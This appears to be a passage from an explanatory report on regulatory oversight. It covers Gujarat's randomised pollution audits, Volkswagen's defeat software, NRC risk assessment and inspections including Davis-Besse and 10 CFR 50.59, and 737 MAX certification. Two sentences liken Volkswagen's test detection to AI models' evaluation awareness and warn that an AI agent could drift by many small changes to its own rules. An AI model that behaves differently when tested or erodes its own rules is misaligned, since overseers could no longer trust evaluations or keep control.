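Each plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so comparing the two groups measures only their combined effect. Separating the effects of random auditor assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements would have required groups with different combinations, and 473 plants were too few for that.

They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally repeats the readings. If auditors earn a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they can't afford to take the samples.

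Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and the ordinary plants. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored against the repeats, which alone may have made some of them more careful.

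### What India adopted

Gujarat kept only part of the package. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but the court did not approve them until 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by an organisation that helped fund the trial, random assignment and fixed fees took effect in 2015. Repeat measurements at the plants had not begun by 2019, but officials were examining the audit reports. Since Duflo and colleagues expected each part to work poorly alone, the trial's 80% reduction is not a safe estimate of this smaller reform's effect. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but continued to let plants certify their own compliance.

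India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental auditors. Rule 13 requires random assignment, but under another provision an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company responsible for the project. If this lets companies choose their auditors, they can again look for lenient ones. The rules leave audit fees to government guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine auditors' credibility. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the ministry did not put the council in charge until March 2026, and application forms for auditors were still to come.

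Some of the same researchers later worked on a trial in Surat that relied less on visits. Sensors at the factories sent the regulator continuous readings of particles from the chimneys. J-PAL reports that factories randomly chosen for a market in pollution permits emitted 20% to 30% less than those under ordinary rules. Because both groups had sensors, this difference measures the effect of the market, not of continuous monitoring.

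### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

Truthful auditors would not have caught Volkswagen. US regulators relied on a laboratory test to approve cars, in which the car stands on rollers and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars and repeat a disputed test. It also makes the test easy for software to recognise, because drivers on the road rarely match the published schedule to the second while keeping the steering wheel still.

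Volkswagen used such software to turn the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduce them in ordinary driving. The controls were supposed to limit nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

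The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, set out to test diesels sold in the United States to persuade European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a presentation by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who did the tests. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, who drove three cars on five routes in California with portable instruments connected to the exhaust. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the results with the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, about 0.043 grams per kilometre. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

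| Car | In the laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

Cars A and B were both Volkswagens. The California laboratory belonged to a public regulator with no reason to favour the company, and its repeated tests of each car gave similar results. More runs would have added nothing, because the software would have detected that each was a test. Evaluation awareness causes the same problem in tests of AI models.

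If anything, the road tests favored the cars, because the team began each one with a warm engine. Engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides when cold, and the laboratory schedule includes a cold start. The team also checked all three cars for fault codes beforehand and found none.

### From a suspicious gap to an admission

A large gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove that a manufacturer cheated, because hills and hard acceleration demand more of an engine than the laboratory schedule does. Car C emitted ten times the limit on the hilly route, and car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars because the sample was so small and the cars differed in manufacturer or exhaust treatment. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, a later West Virginia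 study by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, found gaps in vehicles from another manufacturer. Jeeps from model year 2015 emitted four to eight times the limit in urban and rural driving, and Ram 1500 pickups emitted up to about 25 times the limit on motorways.

The road results, which Thompson and colleagues reported in May 2014, gave the regulators a reason to investigate. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators then used a power that the university team lacked and refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the software. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

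### Europe's road test

The European Union had begun to prepare a road test before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 recent diesels. Almost all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was already drafting the road-test rules. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass both the laboratory test and a drive on public roads with portable instruments before manufacturers can sell them in the EU. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU later lowered this to 1.43 times.

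Roadside sensors, which analyse the exhaust of passing cars, have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test than from those approved shortly before it. These readings are useful evidence because they come from ordinary driving, outside any official test. They cannot show how much of the fall the new rules caused, since manufacturers also faced prosecutions, lawsuits and closer scrutiny after 2015. But the rules probably account for a large part of it, because manufacturers had to fit controls that worked outside the laboratory to pass the road test.

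### What the two remedies cost and assume

The flat fee in the Gujarat remedy was almost twice what plants had been paying, and the colleges repeated one in five of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost, including the plants' new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions. Auditors also lose the right to choose their clients, which matters little for sampling a chimney. But a financial auditor may need months to learn how a large company keeps its books, so the researchers suggest assignments longer than a year for such work.

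The remedy depends on the honesty of the people who repeat the measurements. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with auditors. The remedy also depends on pollution not changing systematically between the two visits. Random variation over ten days makes a single comparison unreliable, but it averages out over many readings, while a habit of reporting low numbers does not. Plants also have little reason to become cleaner if the regulator does not punish polluters.

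Road testing can be cheap compared with the harm it uncovers. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the West Virginia team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, or $23,000 per car. The greater drawback is that road tests are less precise than laboratory tests. In the laboratory, car B's emissions varied by about 0.002 grams per kilometre between runs. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, they averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Despite this variation, an auditor can easily detect an average six times the limit, but would struggle to show that a car was 20% over. Europe's looser limits for road tests allow for some of this uncertainty, so a car can exceed the laboratory limit in ordinary driving and still pass.

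A road test is also reliable only if the car's software cannot detect it and the routes resemble ordinary driving. Portable instruments hang from the back of the car, and the European rules specify the permitted temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a determined manufacturer could still program the car to detect the test. Auditors can make this harder by borrowing cars from ordinary owners and varying the routes without notice. They still need the laboratory test to compare cars under identical conditions, but they can use these road tests to check whether its results hold in ordinary driving.

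## Nuclear power: accident-risk limits, plant inspections and the rule for changes made without approval

A car emits nitrogen oxides every time someone drives it, so a few days of road tests can reveal excessive emissions. Core damage, the overheating that ruins a reactor's fuel and can melt it, is so rare that two reactors with very different risks can both run for decades without it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, wants the frequency of core damage to stay below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. That would take the country's 95 or so reactors more than 300 years, and the US record already includes such an accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The NRC therefore licenses a reactor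 based on calculations, then inspects the equipment and people on which those calculations depend.

### The 1986 safety goals and the working limits

In 1986 the NRC set two numerical safety goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so this limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

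These goals define the outcome that matters, but engineers cannot design a valve to meet them. The NRC later adopted two working limits that relate more directly to the plant's equipment. They are the core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early release, meaning an escape of radioactive material large enough to kill people nearby and too fast for them to leave first. Suppose such a release would kill 3% of the people within a mile. Their annual risk of death at the working limit is then 0.00001 × 0.03, or 3 in 10 million, which is within the first goal.

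The goals and working limits are not conditions of a licence. For most existing plants, the licence rests on a fixed list of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. The applicant must show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant would survive each of them even if a safety component failed at the same moment. The results go into a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, uses "deterministic" for rules like these, which do not consider how likely an accident is. In a 1995 policy, the NRC called for wider use of probabilities to complement the deterministic rules.

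### Building a rare accident out of common failures

The working limits rely on probabilistic risk assessment. This method uses the rates of failures that happen often enough to count, such as a pump not starting, to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

The analyst first lists the initiating events that could disturb the plant, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimates how often each occurs. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree breaks each system's failure down into component failures and operator mistakes. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path through the event tree and adds up the paths that end in core damage. Comparing the plant with the 1986 goals requires further stages, which estimate how often the containment building would then fail, where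 the wind would carry the release and how many people would die.

Here is a small event tree with invented numbers. A plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators and needs only one, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core for a few hours, but it fails 5% of the time. If the pump works, grid power must return before the pump's batteries run flat, and 20% of the time it returns too late.

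| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, pump works, grid returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.0000152 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, pump works, grid returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.2 | 0.0000038 | Damaged |
| Both generators and the pump fail | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.000001 | Damaged |

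The two damaging paths add up to 0.0000048 per year, or about once in 208,000 years. That is about 5% of the working limit, and a real assessment adds many thousands of other paths. The tree also helps engineers decide what to improve. Here, bigger batteries would reduce the risk more than a better pump, because almost four-fifths of the risk comes from grid power returning late.

### Shared causes and missing paths

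The 0.0004 chance that both generators fail is 0.02 × 0.02, which is correct only if they fail independently. But they may burn fuel from the same contaminated delivery, or the same mechanic may have made the same mistake on both. Suppose one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.019 × 0.019 from separate ones, or about 0.00136. The plant's core-damage frequency more than triples, although each generator is as reliable as before.

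Shared causes also limit the benefit of adding spares. A third generator would cut the chance of losing all of them by 98% if failures were independent, but by only 26% if the shared cause disables all three.

An analyst can add shared causes to the model, and modern assessments do include them. A path that nobody thought of is harder to deal with. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and disables the generators and batteries. This path alone would add 0.0001 per year, which is about 20 times the total for the whole tree above and equal to the working limit for all paths combined. A reviewer who checked every multiplication in the original tree would find no mistake. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the external power, the tsunami that followed disabled the emergency generators or the switchgear that connected them, and three reactors melted down.

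This is why the NRC also requires defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all rely on the same thing. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes three physical barriers in a common type of reactor. Metal tubing encloses the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the core, and a steel containment inside a concrete building encloses the vessel. A containment building can hold back radioactive material even if nobody foresaw why the core melted. But barriers can also share causes of failure. At Fukushima, the loss of power also made it much harder to cool and vent the containments.

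### Part 53 and the choice of risk measure

Most US reactor rules were developed for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53, a set of rules in force since 29 April 2026, gives developers of other designs an optional route that is closer to an outcome-based rule. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, describes the main features of Part 53.

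The limit for design-basis accidents is a dose of 25 rem, five times what an American nuclear worker may receive in a year. It applies to a person who spends two hours at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area, and to a person at the outer edge of the thinly populated zone around that area. For other accidents, including rarer and more severe ones, the applicant proposes "comprehensive risk metrics" and the NRC decides whether they are acceptable.

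A good reason not to fix the measure in advance is that core damage means little in a reactor fuelled by liquid salt, where the fuel is molten during normal operation. The developer of such a reactor might instead propose the frequency of releases above a certain size, or the risk to neighbours that the 1986 goals describe. But if each developer uses a different measure, designs become harder to compare, and developers have an incentive to pick measures that favour their own designs. Preventing this depends largely on how firmly the NRC's reviewers object.

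Part 53 also drops several prescriptive criteria. The general design criteria, which specify the systems a water-cooled reactor plant must have, do not apply. Applicants must assess for themselves which failures and hazards could endanger the public. Part 53 no longer requires a separate assessment of aircraft impact, and applicants may use inspection codes from outside the nuclear industry where the equipment's safety significance allows. An applicant may justify a site in a more populated area by weighing its risks and benefits to society.

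Defence in depth is still required, but in a looser form. For events other than design-basis accidents, an applicant may not rely only on one engineered feature, one human action or one programme of procedures. But the plant does not have to withstand every possible single failure if other measures provide defence in depth. These measures can include physical properties of the design, such as a reaction that slows down as the reactor heats up.

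Part 53 puts more weight on risk assessment for the designs with the least operating experience. Decades of records show how often a water pump fails, but a developer with a new type of coolant has far fewer records, so its fault trees will rely more on expert judgement and less on recorded failures.

### How the NRC watches a running plant

Since April 2000, the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to check whether a plant still resembles the one described in its risk assessment. The process covers seven areas, called cornerstones, ranging from events that could start an accident to protection against sabotage.

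Some of the information comes from performance indicators that operators report themselves, including the number of unplanned shutdowns, the time that safety systems were out of service and the rate at which coolant leaks. These problems are common enough to measure, unlike meltdowns. The rest comes from inspections by at least two resident inspectors at each site and by specialists who visit from the NRC's regional offices. Every plant gets the same baseline inspections, and plants with problems get more.

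When inspectors find a problem, they first ask whether it is a performance deficiency. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), this means the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. Inspectors set minor deficiencies aside. The rest become findings, which the NRC rates green, white, yellow or red. If a finding affects the risk of core damage, the rating depends on the estimated increase in that risk. Green means less than 1 in a million per year, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000 and red anything higher. The operator must correct even minor violations, but only findings rated white or worse bring extra oversight.

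The colours let the NRC rate a broken pump and a badly trained operator on the same scale. Any errors in the risk assessment also carry over to the colours. If the assessment leaves out a way for the plant to fail, an inspector who notices early signs of that failure may rate them green or minor.

### Davis-Besse: green ratings and a hole in the reactor

This happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had only green ratings from the start of the new system until March 2002. Its cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel. The water was leaking through cracks in one of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel.

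Increased leakage was one of many signs of the corrosion. Until mid-1998, leakage from unidentified sources was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, and settled at 0.15 to 0.25 after the operator, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve. According to GAO, the NRC did not pursue the remaining increase because leakage was below the limit of 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle responsible for the worst corrosion had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

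Before 1998, staff seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they had to clean boric acid off them 28 times. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust. NRC inspectors knew about all this and, in their 1999 reports, called it a distraction to plant staff. A FirstEnergy official said they had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs in 2000 of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor's lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs and said he would not have thought them significant at the time.

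The inspectors did not know what the signs meant, although other people at the NRC did. *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the NRC's own inquiry, describes tests in which boric acid solutions corroded steel at around 4 inches a year, at leak rates too small for existing systems to measure. Few NRC staff knew of these results, and most assumed that the leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals.

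The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so NRC managers spent less time on Davis-Besse and sent their scarce engineers to plants with known problems. In 2000 the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion control because inspectors had rarely found time to use it. The new oversight system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leaks, which were below the limit, no longer appeared in them.

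In the spring of 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles in reactors of the same make as FirstEnergy's. The NRC asked plants at similar risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, which required a shutdown. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled its reactor the following spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to base an order on leakage, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant. The two sides eventually agreed to a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

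In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle saw it tip sideways. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple next to it, where acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, held back the pressurised water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and a meltdown would have been likely unless the emergency systems worked. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but this estimate was very uncertain.

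### What was wrong with the risk estimate

The NRC had calculated the risk of letting Davis-Besse run for the extra weeks. It put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such a loss would lead to core damage, 1 in 370. The product is an added core-damage frequency of about 1 in 18,500 per year. For the seven weeks, the NRC gave a probability of 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks at 1 in 18,500 per year actually comes to about 1 in 140,000.)

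GAO asked three engineering professors to examine this estimate. They objected mainly that it left out corrosion of the lid. It covered only cracks running around a nozzle, which could snap the nozzle off. Cracks running along a nozzle were less likely to do that, but they let more acid reach the steel, and one such crack was the main source of the leak. French plants had found corrosion of the lid in the previous decade. The professors also faulted the NRC for not calculating a margin of error, which they thought would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

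Even this underestimate exceeded the limits in the NRC's own guidance. For licence changes, the agency normally refused anything that raised the core-damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and wanted further analysis for anything above 1 in a million. The estimated increase at Davis-Besse was more than five times the higher threshold and roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. In separate guidance on temporary relaxations, the suggested ceiling was 1 in 2 million for the whole period. The NRC's figure, 1 in 200,000, was ten times that. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. They also denied having used the 1 in 200,000 figure, although it appears in the assessment they sent to FirstEnergy.

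GAO could not determine how much the estimate had influenced the NRC's decision. One official said he had relied largely on it, and another said he had ignored it. The NRC kept no record of the key meetings and took a year to explain the decision in writing. In September 2001 its staff had concluded that the plant failed four of five safety principles, and nobody recorded how FirstEnergy's later concessions changed that conclusion. One concession was to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand, but the NRC learned after agreeing to the delay that the operator would also have other duties.

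The Davis-Besse case counts against both the calculation and the inspections, but more against the inspections. The inspectors had evidence of corrosion for three years and needed only to ask a specialist where the rust was coming from, whereas a better calculation would have required someone to think of corrosion. FirstEnergy later paid the NRC more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The NRC introduced stricter inspections for cracks and corrosion, and many operators fitted new lids made with more resistant alloys.

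### The decision to cut inspections by 38%

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the oversight system since it began. The staff's proposal, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), would cut direct inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
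|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |

*Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision, which changed some details of the staff's proposal. The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection of how operators find and fix problems. The commissioners kept it but made it smaller and less frequent. The staff had also proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, in place of inspections that averaged 280 hours. The commissioners made it every three years, which reduces the average to about 58 hours a year. The final reduction may therefore differ somewhat from 38%, the figure the NRC still used in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

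The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 required the NRC to reduce the burden on operators. But its staff also argued that plants had become safer while inspection hours had barely changed. The number of events per year that could have been a step towards core damage had fallen by about 60% since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns had roughly halved, and findings worse than green had fallen by about 70%.

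These trends are good evidence that plants improved, particularly the first two, which depend little on how strict an inspector is. They are weaker evidence that plants need less inspection. All the improvement took place while inspectors spent about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so it cannot show how operators will behave with 1,245. The staff accepted that they could not derive the right number of hours from the trends. They also looked for procedures that had produced few findings and cut many of them. A procedure may produce few findings because it is unnecessary, or because operators keep the equipment in order when they know it will be inspected.

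The staff listed several drawbacks, including that inspectors may miss hidden faults without large teams and detailed design reviews, and may be slower to spot early signs of decline. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," one NRC employee told CNN. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected to a related decision to phase out the mock terrorist attacks that the NRC runs at each plant every three years.

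A change to how the NRC screens inspection findings has had less attention. A problem must now generally have had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job, to count as more than minor. Under the staff's proposal, a problem that might make equipment less reliable in future is minor, and so is a loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment working. The new criteria took effect on 18 May 2026. The staff wanted consistency because inspectors in different regions had long applied the old criteria differently. But inspection reports stopped mentioning the leaks at Davis-Besse because they were below a threshold, and a higher threshold makes it more likely that reports will omit other early signs. The head of the NRC's Region III, which oversees Davis-Besse, declined to concur with the proposal. The NRC has published neither the objection to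 the change nor its answer.

The proposal also reduces the hours that inspectors spend on boric acid corrosion. This may be reasonable, since many plants now have more resistant lids. But the reduction assumes that the corrosion is under control, which the NRC and the industry also believed in the 1990s.

The NRC already struggled to complete the larger programme. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026), it rated itself red for completing baseline inspections and for issuing inspection reports on time. It blamed the government shutdown late that year and expected both ratings to recover in 2026. That explanation is plausible, but it means that inspections were incomplete in the old programme's last full year. The NRC plans to assess the effects of the cuts by December 2028. It has postponed a review of its engineering inspections,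 due after January 2027, that would have tested the old programme before the NRC replaced it.

### Changing a licensed plant without asking

Operators constantly replace parts, rewrite procedures and update software. If the NRC had to approve every change, it would do little else, and operators might put off improvements. A regulation called 10 CFR 50.59 therefore lets an operator change an approved plant without permission unless the change meets any of eight conditions. The operator must ask first if the change would:

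- make an accident that the safety analysis report covers more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident;
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
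- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of calculation that the report used to establish the plant's safety.

The NRC added the word "minimally" in a revision that it proposed in 1998 and completed in 1999. Under the older wording, an operator needed approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased", which could apply to almost any change.

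The operator first checks whether the change affects the technical specifications, the operating limits in the licence, because changes to those always need approval. An engineer then screens the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function or method that the safety analysis report describes. If not, the operator may go ahead. Otherwise, engineers work through the eight conditions and write down their reasons.

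Suppose an operator wants to replace the controls on two emergency pumps with two copies of the same digital controller. Each copy may be more reliable than the old controls, so the change would meet the second condition. But a single software fault could now stop both pumps at once. If the original analysis covered only the loss of one pump, this is a malfunction with a new result, and the operator must get approval first. The sixth condition gives some protection against failures with a shared cause, provided that the engineer thinks of the fault.

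The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and must send the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every two years. The summary can omit changes that the engineer screened out. NRC inspectors read a sample of the evaluations and screenings, often after the new equipment is running.

The party that wants the change therefore decides whether it needs approval. At San Onofre in California, the operator concluded under 50.59 that the design of its new steam generators did not itself need approval, and it installed them between 2009 and 2011. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked. Many other tubes were badly worn because a computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow past them. The operator closed both reactors permanently in 2013. A full review would have given a second group of engineers a reason to examine the design, though it might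 not have caught the error, since the NRC could have accepted the same model.

### Many small changes

The plant as a whole can drift away from the one the NRC approved even if each change passes the test. Operators regularly update the safety analysis report and compare each new change with the updated version, which already includes the small increases from earlier changes.

Under industry guidance that the NRC endorses, an increase in the calculated dose from an accident counts as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining gap to the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 rem and the calculated dose is 5, which leaves a gap of 20. The first change may add 2 rem and the second 1.8. After n changes that each use the full allowance, the remaining gap is 20 × 0.9ⁿ. After seven, the gap is 9.6 rem, and the calculated dose has risen from 5 to 15.4 without the NRC approving any of the increases.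 The dose never reaches the limit, because the permitted steps keep shrinking, but the margin is now less than half of what the NRC originally approved. Few plants would make seven such changes in a row, but the test allows it. An AI agent that makes many small permitted changes to its own rules could drift in the same way, and much faster.

One remedy is to recalculate the whole plant's risk periodically and compare it with the original figure instead of the latest one. The NRC may soon give risk assessment a larger role in these decisions, though for a different purpose. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026, would let operators use risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Operators with an approved programme for testing their models could also change some methods of calculation without approval. According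 to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators would still have to consider defence in depth and safety margins, and the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Risk results could help the NRC spend its time on the changes that matter, and a well-maintained model captures how several changes combine. But the model covers only the failures that someone has put into it. The Davis-Besse estimate, for example, included no added risk from a corroding lid.

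The proposal would also make later inspection more important just as the NRC does less of it. As part of the 2026 cuts, the NRC's staff abolished the separate procedure for inspecting plant modifications and moved its contents elsewhere, partly into the new engineering inspection. They argued that an annual inspection would reach important modifications sooner. The commissioners accepted the merger but scheduled the inspection only every three years, so a faulty change could now remain in place for that long before an engineering team looks at it.

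## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was also a modification of an approved design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved the 737 in 1967, and Boeing has altered it repeatedly since. A reactor operator can make many changes without asking the NRC, but Boeing needed the FAA's approval for the MAX. It applied in June 2012 and waited almost five years. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

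### From the rulebook to a type certificate

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before airlines can fly passengers in the aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, which lists the rules the design must meet and the dated version of each. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, which may be analysis, testing or both. The FAA describes methods it accepts in advisory circulars, but a manufacturer may propose others. The two sides record these negotiations in issue papers, all of which must be closed before approval. If a design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. Engineers then examine the evidence and make a finding of compliance for each rule.

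A new aircraft design must meet the latest rules. When a manufacturer modifies an existing design, the Changed Product Rule generally applies the latest rules only to the changed parts and the parts those changes affect. Even for those parts, an older version of a rule may apply if the newer version would add little safety or be impractical. The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of rules, the oldest from 1967 and the newest from after 2012.

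After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the approval. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when a design is too old to support newer safety measures. Boeing had justified some exceptions by arguing that differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might confuse pilots. This argument depended on MAX pilots already knowing the older model, but some airlines had never bought a 737 before, and the first officer on the second flight to crash had gone straight to the MAX.

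### One in a billion

The main safety rule for aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, allows a failure to be more likely the less harm it does. The FAA's advisory circular on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives approximate limits for the average probability per flight hour of each failure condition.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
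| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation made decades ago. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed, as a convenient guess, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided that rate equally among them to get a limit of one per billion hours for each. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended risk.

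A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 450 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of one in a billion per hour would occur 0.45 times on average over that period, so more likely than not, none of the aircraft would ever experience it. No manufacturer could confirm such a low rate with test flights, because the zero-failure bound requires about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers use fault trees instead, as they do for reactors.

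In addition to the calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure appears. This gives some protection against a badly estimated probability. The FAA's guidance had long included this principle, but the general rule did not until September 2024, when the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect. The earlier wording, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable".

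This method is weakest in its treatment of pilot error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how likely a crew is to make a mistake. If pilots can be expected to recognise a failure and the remedy does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will carry it out. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilots respond correctly, which they fail to do one time in 100. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit. But if the analyst assumes that pilots always respond correctly, the same fault may count as major, which is acceptable at a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours.

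### How the rating sets the amount of evidence

The severity rating also determines how much work the manufacturer must do. For a minor failure, the FAA does not require a calculated probability. For a hazardous or catastrophic one, it normally expects a detailed analysis of the possible causes and their combinations.

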